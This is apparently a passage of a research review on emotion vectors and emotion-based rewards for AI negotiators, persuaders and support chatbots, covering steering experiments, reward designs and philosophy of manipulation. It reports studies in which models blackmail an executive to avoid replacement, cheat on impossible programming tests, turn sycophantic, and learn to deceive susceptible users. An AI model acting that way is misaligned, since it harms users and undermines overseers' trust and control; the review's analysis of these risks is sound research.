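The detailed results show another side effect. When the probes flagged a claim that was actually right, the original model stood by it about a third of the time, but the trained model almost never did. This is because the reward gave nothing for maintaining a claim. The harm was small, at about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% already includes it. But a reward for soothing angry customers could similarly teach a model to soothe everybody if it gave nothing for leaving calm customers alone.

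### Facts have an answer key

The probes could learn to recognise a good correction because Gemini could look up the facts. In one answer, Gemma said the European Commission blocked a merger of Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The correct year is 2019, and that doesn't depend on Gemma's activations. Gemini's labels weren't perfect, and the same set-up graded the final results, but the team could check more than 500 examples by hand with their own searches.

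A label for "rich emotion" is harder to define. A developer could ask customers whether they were annoyed and train a probe to predict the answers. That might be a sensible reward, but it would need outside labels, as the facts did. If the developer instead asked an AI judge which replies showed a rich understanding of emotion, the judge might just prefer replies full of emotional language. Counting active emotion vectors would need no labels, but it would be another intrinsic reward, with no protection against the kind of collapse seen in mathematics.

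*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* shows that emotion labels can be wrong. Its probes sort about 400,000 short texts, mostly Reddit comments, into six basic emotions and "neutral". A Qwen model produced the labels, so the probes learned to reproduce that model's labels. One text in the paper, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labeled "sadness". A reward trained on such labels would pass their mistakes on to the model being trained with it.

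The same work suggests that probes add less as models grow. The smallest Qwen model named the right emotion 51% of the time when asked directly, while a probe on its activations was right 72% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 79% and 81%. A large model can apparently state most of what it represents about basic emotions, although a probe may still help with finer distinctions.

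A developer would also have to decide where in the conversation to apply the probe. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors at the end of a user's message and again just before Claude's reply. Across eight conversations in which the user's and Claude's emotions ought to differ, the two measurements were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The measurement just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply well (0.87). A reward based on that measurement would therefore depend mostly on the emotion the model was about to express. To reward the model's reading of the customer's emotions, the developer would have to measure somewhere else, or use the separate directions that represent the other speaker's emotions.

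A model can have one of these abilities without the other. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* answered only 18% of angry messages in an angry tone, and customers usually wouldn't want an angry reply. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) makes the opposite point, that a reply can seem empathetic because the model learned a pattern of positive language in training, not because it robustly represents how the user feels.

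### Vectors for 171 emotions

To find their emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. It was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to show a character's fear, for example, through actions, thoughts or dialogue.

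The team then fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its activations. They averaged these over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

$$v_{\text{fear}} = \bar{h}_{\text{fear}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as characters and a plot. The team also removed the main patterns they found in emotionally neutral conversations. On other texts, each vector responded most strongly to passages that expressed its emotion. The "desperate" vector also made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

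The direction along which the vectors vary most runs roughly from fear to joy and accounts for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, it correlated strongly with how pleasant they found each one (r = 0.81). The next direction accounts for 15% and roughly follows intensity (r = 0.66). These two directions are valence and arousal, which the emotion tree lacks.

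This doesn't make good organisation a good target for a reward. Sofroniew and colleagues regard the arrangement as a sanity check and expect that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words themselves might find something similar. What the vectors do matters more than how they are arranged.

### From preferences to blackmail

The team tested this first on preferences. Claude chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the team turned its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The team then steered with one vector at a time while Claude read the descriptions of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen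 half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. The steering strength was 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 in the other tests.

In another test, strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear, and weakening them made it harsher. In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the idea. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. With the "calm" vector weakened, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. Rewarding warmth in negotiations could therefore produce a model that agrees too easily, as has happened when developers trained models to be warmer.

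The effects on cheating were larger. In seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the team turned the "desperate" vector down as far as they tried, and about 70% when they turned it up by the same amount. One task was to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a simple formula gave the right totals. The cheating solution checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, so it would have silently given wrong totals for some other lists.

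In the blackmail test, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It discovered from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. With steering at a strength of 0.05, the results for this test and the list-adding task were:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
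| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version too often recognised that it was being tested, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that it rarely blackmails anyone. The figures are therefore good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but a poor estimate of how often a real assistant would blackmail someone.

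The effect on blackmail also depended on the specific emotion and its strength, not just on whether the emotion was negative. Both the "happy" and "sad" vectors made blackmail less common. A little extra anger made it more common, but a lot of anger led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently because the model hesitated less.

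The effects didn't always show in the text, which may be the most worrying detail for anyone training a negotiator. When the team turned "calm" down, Claude wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before cheating. But when they turned "desperate" up, it cheated on the list task while sounding composed and methodical.

This is a reason to worry about emotion rewards in general. Negotiators who express negative emotions tend to win concessions, so a reward for good prices and emotional replies might favour a seller that pleads it will lose its job without the sale. If training produced such pleas by making the "desperate" representation more active, and the increase carried over to other work, the same model might be more likely to cheat when a programming task went badly, which tests of its negotiating alone would not reveal.

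### Does this hold for other models?

The finding that emotion directions affect what models write has held up well in other models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering shifted the target emotion in the expected direction in all nine models tested. The effects on behavior are less consistent. *Under Pressure* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two small models had to choose between doing a task properly and taking a shortcut. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 45%. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, both effects were reversed. The test used only four prompts, so the reversal may be chance, but a vector's label does not guarantee how it will affect behavior.

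In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Their method, E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activations into many features, to find the features that change with emotion. When they steered with randomly chosen features, performance varied 71% less, so most of the effect seems to come from the emotional features.

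Their safety results partly agree with Anthropic's. Lower arousal reduced the risk of harmful output by 22% compared with a neutral setting, which fits the effect of calm on Claude. A mildly negative valence reduced it by 53%. That result and the finding that happiness and love made Claude more sycophantic both count against the intuitive idea that a more cheerful model is safer.

Most of the effects also reversed at some point. On reasoning problems, slightly raised arousal improved the success rate by 4.7%, but more extreme settings lowered it. In multi-step tasks that required planning, deciding and acting, a moderate increase in dominance improved overall success by 28%. A reward that kept rising with the strength of an emotion would push the model past the best setting. A developer would need to reward a moderate level instead, and the best level differed between tasks.

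Strong steering can also damage a model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Some of the extreme behaviour in such experiments may come from pushing activations into a state the model would never reach by itself.

### Steering is not training

A defender of emotion rewards could fairly reply that these experiments steered running models rather than trained them. Steering adds the same vector throughout a passage, whether or not it suits the text, and the effect disappears when the steering stops. Training changes the parameters, and a model can respond to a reward in many ways. If a frozen copy of the model computes the reward, the model being trained might earn it just by learning some calmer phrases.

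The Goodfire results give this reply some support. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Training had apparently not disturbed the representations the probes relied on, although Prasad and colleagues were studying facts and did not try to change anything emotional.

Other results suggest that training can change emotional representations broadly. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training, the stage that turned it into an assistant. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active just before Claude's replies, while "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions (r = 0.90), so they were not limited to situations where gloom might be appropriate.

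*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) comes closer to a deliberate emotional reward. Gemma models tend to express distress when users repeatedly reject their answers. The researchers reduced this in one model with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. The training also worked for other kinds of questions, tones of voice and conversation lengths. It reduced negative emotion in the activations as well as in the text. This is good if the aim is a less distressed model, but it also shows that training on emotional replies can affect representations that a model uses elsewhere.

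It is still unclear whether training on negotiations would change a model's emotion representations enough to affect its behavior in other tasks. A developer could find out by running the programming and blackmail tests on the same model before and after the training. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, like the ones Goodfire used, would probably miss such a change.

Sofroniew and colleagues write that "directly rewarding or punishing emotional expression is fraught". If developers penalise displays of negative emotion, a model may learn to hide the emotion while the representation still affects its behaviour, and it could learn to conceal other things too. Suppressing the negative representations themselves could also leave a model less able to recognise when something is wrong, as with the Tylenol overdose. The researchers prefer a balanced emotional profile, like that of a trusted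 adviser who can disagree warmly, and suggest building it partly through the choice of pretraining texts. They say they are highly uncertain about all of this.

Prasad and colleagues are more optimistic about probes as rewards and want to try them on problems such as sycophancy. They call for more work, though, on how reliable the frozen copy remains under further training. Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors mainly as a warning system. A developer could train a negotiator on some other reward, monitor the activation of the "desperate" vector during training, and investigate if it began to rise.

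## Rewarding bargaining results or the other party's feelings

To train a model to haggle, persuade or console, some developers reward the result, such as the price agreed. Others base the reward on a judge model's scores or on the other party's mood. None of the systems described here rewards a model for how it organises emotions, so none is a direct test of the tree reward. But they show what a developer could use instead, and some of the ways those alternatives go wrong.

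### Searching for a sequence of emotions

A program can tell a model which emotion to express at each turn without changing the model's parameters. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, searched for good sequences of such instructions for a buyer. The options were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The search started with random sequences, tried each one in simulated haggling, kept the best, and made new ones by mixing and randomly altering them. A sequence that led to a deal earned

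$$R = \alpha\,\frac{b}{e}$$

where $b$ is the share of the asking price that the buyer saved, $e$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha$ is a constant. A sequence that led to no deal earned 0.

The team used 20 bargaining scenarios from a dataset based on Craigslist adverts, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers. In all nine pairings, buyers with evolved sequences of emotions saved more than buyers with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion. In one set of runs, average savings rose from 11.4% after one round of evolution to 41.7% after five. Buyers who stayed angry or sad often got better prices than buyers without instructions, but their negotiations also broke down more often. Happy buyers got worse prices. These results match the findings on negative emotions in human negotiators.

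Dividing the savings by the number of rounds rewards speed heavily. On a $1,000 bicycle, a buyer who saves $200 in 4 rounds earns the same reward as one who saves $500 in 10, though most people would gladly accept six more rounds to save another $300. In practice, the effect on savings was small. When the team subtracted the number of rounds instead of dividing by it, savings rose only from 39.4% to 40.5%, and negotiations took 7.5 rounds instead of 5.8.

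The evolved buyers' near-100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts told both sides to strongly consider accepting once their prices were within $10 of each other. The team also lists as a limitation that it didn't compare the evolved sequences with random ones.

Several of the same researchers then studied debt collection in *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their creditor model moved between the same seven emotions according to a table of 49 probabilities, one for each possible change. An optimisation program used the results of earlier negotiations to choose which tables to try next. The reward favoured fast repayment and short negotiations.

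A creditor could exploit this reward by accepting whatever the debtor proposed in the first round, which would earn a perfect score however long the debtor got to pay. The text describes the penalty as the repayment time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the printed formula divides by the repayment time. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so an agreement in the first round has no penalty in either version.

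The creditor in the experiments didn't do this. On 100 invented debts, it reached agreement more often than a creditor without emotional instructions, and on much better terms. The size of the gain is uncertain, because one of the original success rates is 68.2% in the text and 88.2% in the results table. The paper also reports average improvements of both 46.2% and 31.1%, but each figure matches the best single pairing of models rather than an average. Averaging the table's rows gives a rise of about 14 percentage points.

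In one pairing, the creditor learned to switch from neutral to sad 96% of the time, perhaps to win sympathy. Even if feigning sadness works, that does not make it acceptable for a debt collector to do so.

### Choosing an emotion and learning to express it

A model told to be angry might firmly reject a bad offer, or it might make a threat it can't carry out. *EmoDistill* therefore trains a negotiator both to choose one of 28 emotions and to express it in words.

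Its developers first had Qwen3.5-Plus, a large Alibaba model, negotiate with itself about debt repayment, disaster rescue, the date of an operation and a student's bedtime. For each domain, they ran 80 scenarios 100 times each with randomly chosen emotions, which produced 8,000 dialogues. All later training used these dialogues, because holding new negotiations after every update would have cost much more.

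To learn which emotions work, the program gave each dialogue a score based on who conceded:

$$R = \sum_t w(t)\,\left(\Delta_t^{\text{other}} - \Delta_t^{\text{own}}\right) + R^{\text{end}}$$

$\Delta_t^{\text{other}}$ is how far the other party moved towards the model's target at turn $t$, and $\Delta_t^{\text{own}}$ is how far the model retreated from it. Both are fractions of the gap between the other party's opening position and the model's target. The weight $w(t) = 1 - t/30$ makes early concessions count for more. $R^{\text{end}}$ is +2 for an agreement and −2 for a breakdown.

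Suppose a creditor wants repayment in 30 days and the debtor asks for 90, a gap of 60 days. At turn 3 the debtor comes down to 60 days, conceding half the gap, and the creditor goes up to 42, conceding a fifth. This turn adds 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.27 to the score. At turn 15 the same concessions would add only 0.15. The formula doesn't account for whether the debtor can afford the new date.

The reward also strongly favours agreement. If both sides only move towards each other, a model that gives up everything still scores more than 1, while even the best failed negotiation scores less than −1. A model trained on this reward should therefore learn to accept a terrible deal rather than no deal. Something like this seems to have happened in the surgery domain. When the developers added only the learned choice of emotions to Qwen3.5-Plus, the model reached an agreement in all 20 test scenarios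 and gained nothing in any of them.

A smaller Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned how to express the emotions by imitating the best quarter of the recorded turns. The ranking combined the dialogue's score with a judge's score for each turn. The judge, also Qwen3.5-Plus, rewarded concrete proposals and good use of the facts, and penalised vagueness, repetition and giving in. In a final stage, training the small model directly on the judge's scores made turns with above-average scores more likely.

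The developers measured utility, which is how fully the model achieved its negotiating goals, and averaged it over 20 new scenarios in each domain. They counted a failed negotiation as 0.

| Average utility (%) | Debt | Disaster | Surgery | Bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no emotional instructions | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Large model, random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
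| Large model, learned choice of emotions | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model, untrained | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Small model, full training | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |

The fully trained small model did best in three domains, but in disaster rescue it did worse than before training. Some of its wins are also very small. In the surgery domain, the averages and spread of the scores fit an all-or-nothing pattern in which the fully trained model fully achieved its goal in nine scenarios and the large model without instructions did so in seven. If so, the difference between their averages, 45.0 and 35.0, comes from two scenarios. The developers' claim that the method improves utility "in most settings" is fair.

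The debt results are much stronger. On 100 further debt scenarios, the trained model also beat six versions trained with other standard methods, four of them by a clear margin. But choosing the right emotion seems to be only part of the reason. Random emotions alone raised the large model's utility from 5.0 to 40.6, more than half of the gain from learned choices. Any change from its usual accommodating manner may have helped it hold out against debtors. In the other three domains, random emotions made the results slightly worse.

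To test whether emotion mattered, the developers trained another small model on the same debt dialogues with the emotion labels removed. Utility fell from 72.2 to 38.4, mainly because this model reached a deal in only 50% of scenarios instead of 90%. When it did reach a deal, it got nearly as much (76.7, compared with 80.2).

This shows that the labels were useful, though not necessarily because they were about emotion. Removing them left the model with no instruction about how to approach each turn. It also had to learn from dialogues whose changes in tone were no longer explained by labels. A better comparison would replace the 28 emotions with 28 unemotional tactics, such as citing a deadline or asking for a reason. Imitation without emotion labels had already raised utility from 8.8 to 55.0, so much of the improvement came from general training in negotiation.

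The judge's contribution is also doubtful. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced the original judge in the final stage, it agreed with only 59.3% of the original's preferences, where chance would give about 50%, so the two can't both be good guides to what makes a strong reply. The resulting model scored 63.5, while imitation with emotion labels had already reached 69.8 before the final stage.

The trained negotiator achieved a utility of 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, two large models it hadn't faced in training, but only 13.3 against a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The version trained on debt scored 9.8 in the bedtime domain, less than the untrained model. What the negotiator learned looks more like habits that suit one kind of bargaining than the general understanding of emotion that a tree reward is supposed to produce. All the negotiations were between language models, and the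 developers say nobody should use the system to manipulate people.

### Reference answers, judges and real hotel managers

A developer can also reward a model for replies that resemble a good example. In *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) trained a model for job interviews and for sharing out supplies on a camping trip. Before each reply, the model writes down the user's emotion, its likely cause and a strategy for dealing with it. The training compares each reply with a reference reply that ChatGPT wrote, and the model learns to prefer reasoning that leads to replies closer to the reference.

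Human raters gave the resulting model 4.36 out of 5 for bargaining in job interviews, compared with 4.18 for a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and 3.30 for simple imitation. They also rated its outcomes as slightly fairer. The method's weakness is that similar sentences can describe very different deals. For example, "We can offer you $60,000" and "We can offer you $90,000" differ by one digit. Kajare and colleagues acknowledge that similarity measures are no substitute for results that matter to users.

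The system with the best real-world evidence works for Fliggy, Alibaba's online travel agency. It contacts hotel managers and tries to persuade them to change their prices, for example to match a competitor. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, describe the training method, REPO, which combines three sources of reward. A model trained on 6,632 examples of human preferences scores each reply. A judge model then adds points for style, sticking to the sales procedure and "emotional value", and simple rules check the prices and look for forbidden words. The parts combine as

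$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{pref}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference model's score and $E$ is the total from the judge and the rules, kept between −100 and 100. The sign is chosen so that a higher $E$ always helps. If the preference model gives a reply 2 points, an $E$ of 50 raises the reward to 3 and an $E$ of −50 lowers it to 1. If the preference model gives −2, an $E$ of 50 improves that to −1.

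The judge can therefore strengthen or weaken the preference model's verdict but never reverse it, which limits the damage a bad judge can do. It also means a reply the preference model rates as good can't earn less than 0, even if it breaks every rule. When the team noticed a failure, such as the model negotiating only one of several price requests in a call, they added the case to the judge's instructions, with a penalty, and continued training. This is a practical way to deal with gaming, but it only works if somebody notices the gaming.

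In a live test on 9,653 conversations, 58.9% of hotels responded after the model's opening message, compared with 46.7% for the existing system. Managers agreed to 25.3% of the price requests instead of 19.3%. Zeng and colleagues say this is comparable to human staff.

The existing system, however, was an older dialogue program built around recognising what the caller wants, so we can't tell from the live test how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from the modern language model. Experts who read 30 conversations rated the trained model at 4.63 out of 5 and the same model before training at 3.43, so the training as a whole seems to have helped. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the points for emotional value. The team also measured only whether managers agreed, not whether the new price turned out to be good for the hotel.

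### Rewarding a change of mind

Persuasion often doesn't involve a price, so Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a change of opinion. They drew on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing which information to reveal. One model argues for a claim, and another plays the listener and gives its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). If the listener moves from 3 to 5, the persuader's reward is 2.

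Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a single listener, Llama 3.1 8B, and then tested it on two others. The average shifts after three rounds of argument were:

| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

These figures are for training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The improvement carried over to listeners the persuader hadn't trained against, so the persuader had learned more than how to exploit one model. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Even the untrained persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, so it's hard to guess how far either version would move a person. The study's 45 human participants read transcripts and judged whether the listener model had changed its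 position reasonably, rather than acting as listeners themselves.

The persuaders relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of the proposal. This adds to the doubts about assumption 3, because a model can apparently become more persuasive without relying much on emotion. Cheng and You write that their framework is meant for truthful persuasion, but the reward depends only on the listener's final position, so it is the same for a sound argument and for an invented statistic that the listener believes.

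### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Comforting an upset friend involves no deal, so success depends largely on how the friend feels afterwards. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user's feelings as the reward. DeepSeek-V3 plays a user with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the user would react and updates a mood score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. A conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to 0.

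This training raised the average score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional support conversations, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a mood score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Scores in mathematics and programming barely changed.

In ordinary chat, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, a gain of about 24 points, compared with 66 on the benchmark. Even then, 30% of conversations ended badly. Some of what the model learned was evidently useful outside emotional support, but much of it wasn't.

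Wang and colleagues took several precautions against gaming. They used many kinds of simulated user, so that one trick wouldn't work on all of them, and had the simulator explain every change in mood. In the most successful version, the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Models trained without this step tended to rely on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". The team also checked that the higher scores didn't simply come from longer replies.

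That check rules out one way to game the score, but praise could be another. During training, the model came to use praise and deep empathy much more often, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Another possible explanation is that praise reliably improves a simulated user's mood. The score would rise in either case, so only tests with real users could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

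The method's full name refers to "verifiable emotion rewards", where "verifiable" means that the score follows from written reasoning, not that anyone compared it with a real person's feelings in the same conversation. The team cites earlier evidence that the simulator's scores agree well with psychological questionnaires and ratings of empathy, but that evidence comes from models that weren't trained to raise the score. It therefore has the same limitation as the link between tree size and accuracy.

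The benchmark also can't settle the matter, because by default DeepSeek-V3 plays the user both in training and in the test. When the team tested the model on a stricter version of the simulated user, which accepted fewer suggestions and revealed less about its feelings, the score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. The lower score still suggests that the model hadn't just memorised what pleases one type of user, but both users come from the same family of simulators. Training on the stricter user produced worse results on both tests, probably because the model so rarely succeeded that it had little to learn from.

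A user-emotion reward would be an odd choice for a negotiator, since a seller can easily please a customer by cutting the price. It suits an assistant better, but even then the most helpful reply may not be the most pleasant. Someone excited about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant will probably feel worse after hearing about the risks.

### What happens when pleasing people is the aim

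*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested how training for warmth affects accuracy in five models. The training examples were ordinary answers rewritten to sound warmer. The instructions for rewriting them were to show empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings, but also to "preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change". The models still became less accurate, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

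Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), whose study appeared in *Nature* in April, report that the warmer models were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The result agrees with the experiments in which strengthening the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic.

This training used imitation, with no score for the models to exploit, so warmth had a drawback even when it wasn't rewarded. Rewarding good feelings would probably make the problem worse, since agreeing with a user's false belief is an easy way to get the reward. The mathematics and programming tests in the RLVER experiments wouldn't detect this, since they don't involve an upset user with a mistaken belief.

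Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for approval from simulated users, like a thumbs-up in a chatbot, in settings that resembled everyday use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were susceptible to it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

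Such behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a susceptible user, an inspector who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-thirds chance of seeing none of them ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the targeted users are the ones giving approval. Better emotional understanding could make this worse by helping a model work out who is lonely, anxious or easily led.

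These users were simulated, but a milder version of the problem affected real users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

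In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the same account, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes in the update, which each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, though it is what one would expect from the simulations.

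Rewarding a model for approval doesn't always make it cheerful. Someone furious with their sister may prefer a reply that takes their side to one that calms them down. Such a reply can earn a thumbs-up and leave the person angrier.

### How the rewards compare

The rewards fail in different ways, and the cost falls on different people:

| | Outcome reward | Judge's score | User-emotion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
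| What is measured | Price, repayment date or change of opinion | How good each reply looks | Mood or approval |
| Who supplies it | The record of the deal, or the listener | Usually another language model | A simulated user, or real users who rate replies |
| How a model can game it | False claims and pressure, or a bad deal if any agreement earns a bonus | Replies that impress the judge but achieve little | Praise, agreement with false beliefs, targeting susceptible users |
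| Who bears the harm | Mainly the counterpart, or the model's own user after a bad deal | Mainly the model's own user | The person whose mood is rewarded |

A model can't raise any of these rewards just by shifting probability between emotion words, as it could with a tree reward. An outcome reward is the hardest to fake because it depends on the actual price. It is also the most likely to lead a model to use real skill against the other party.

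Combining rewards helps when one makes up for a weakness in another, as the rules about prices do in Fliggy's system. Rewarding the customer's mood as well as the price doesn't protect the customer in this way, because the combined reward is highest when the customer pays too much and feels good about it. GPT-4o's sale of a $50 acorn to a delighted customer would have scored very well on both.

A developer could guard against this by delaying part of the reward until the day after a sale, when the customer would learn what similar items usually cost and say whether they would buy from the same seller again. These answers would be slow and expensive to collect, and they would have to come from real customers, because simulated customers have no real money to lose.

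## When emotional persuasion becomes manipulation

A customer who happily pays $50 for an acorn has lost money, but whether the seller wronged them depends on how it got them to agree. Assessing Assumption 4, that better persuasion and negotiation are worth having, therefore requires distinguishing acceptable influence from manipulation, as well as tallying who gains and who loses. Philosophers disagree about where to draw that line.

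### Persuasion, coercion and deception

AI researchers often call any change of mind "persuasion", whatever caused it, but philosophers usually use the word more narrowly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay, or if she points out that people shop later on summer evenings, so they would earn more commission. Either way, she openly gives them something to weigh up, and they can still refuse. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening to sack people who couldn't find another job. If she has no authority to sack anyone, she also deceives them by making them believe something false.

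Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually contrast it with coercion and rational persuasion, and many treat deception as a form of it. But a manipulator doesn't have to lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

Four cases help to show where the main definitions differ:

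- A doctor honestly tells a smoker that he could lose a leg, and the fright makes him quit.
- A seller talks up an ordinary acorn, as GPT-4o did, until a delighted customer pays $50.
- A debt-collection agent writes angry messages because anger gets debts paid.
- A companion chatbot consoles a lonely user because consoled users keep talking.

### Reason and fitting emotions

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this excludes all four cases, since the smoker, the customer, the debtor and the lonely user can all think about what to do. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational, but then the doctor may be a manipulator for causing fear. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists other awkward results, such as that dressing up for a job interview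 would be manipulative. Defenders could reply that some emotional appeals are rational, but they would then have to explain which ones, which is roughly the question the definition was meant to answer.

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. By this standard, the doctor isn't manipulating the smoker, because the smoker's fear fits the danger. Exaggerating the risk tenfold would be manipulation. The acorn seller is also manipulating, because an ordinary acorn doesn't merit that much excitement.

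Philosophers disagree about whose standards should determine whether a person's belief or feeling is faulty. Noggle's original version uses the manipulator's standards, which is awkward for language models because we would first have to establish what a model considers a fitting emotion. Other philosophers ask whether the emotion really is unfitting, and that test is easier to apply to a machine.

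The debt agent is a problem for both versions. Suppose the debtor correctly sees that the agent's messages are angry, feels no more guilt than the debt deserves, and pays to make the messages stop. The debtor's beliefs and feelings are not faulty, yet many people would call this manipulation. Some philosophers therefore add that pressure can be manipulative even when it is too weak to be coercion. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats giving in to such pressure as another kind of mistake, a failure to do what one judges best. A debtor who knows that the rent should come first but pays the collector with the rent money has made this mistake, but it is less clear that everyone who yields to pressure makes it.

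### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues argue that influence is manipulative when it is hidden. They imagine a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who openly tempt the person with martinis aren't manipulating them, even if the person gives in. But it is manipulation when other friends secretly arrange for the person to see articles about the calories in alcohol, even though the articles are accurate and the person is better off.

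On this account the companion is the clearest case of manipulation, because the user thinks the consolation is for their benefit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation similarly, as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The debt agent is a less clear case because the debtor can see the anger, but they probably take it for a reaction to the missed payments and don't suspect that a program chose it because it works. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it undermines assumptions that people can normally rely on, as the agent's anger seems to do.

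The main objection to defining manipulation as covert influence is that some manipulation is obvious. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. Susser and colleagues reply that if she knows what he is doing, he hasn't manipulated her, but has either coerced her or moved her with a bad reason. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) accept that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but warn that it can fail in cases like guilt trips.

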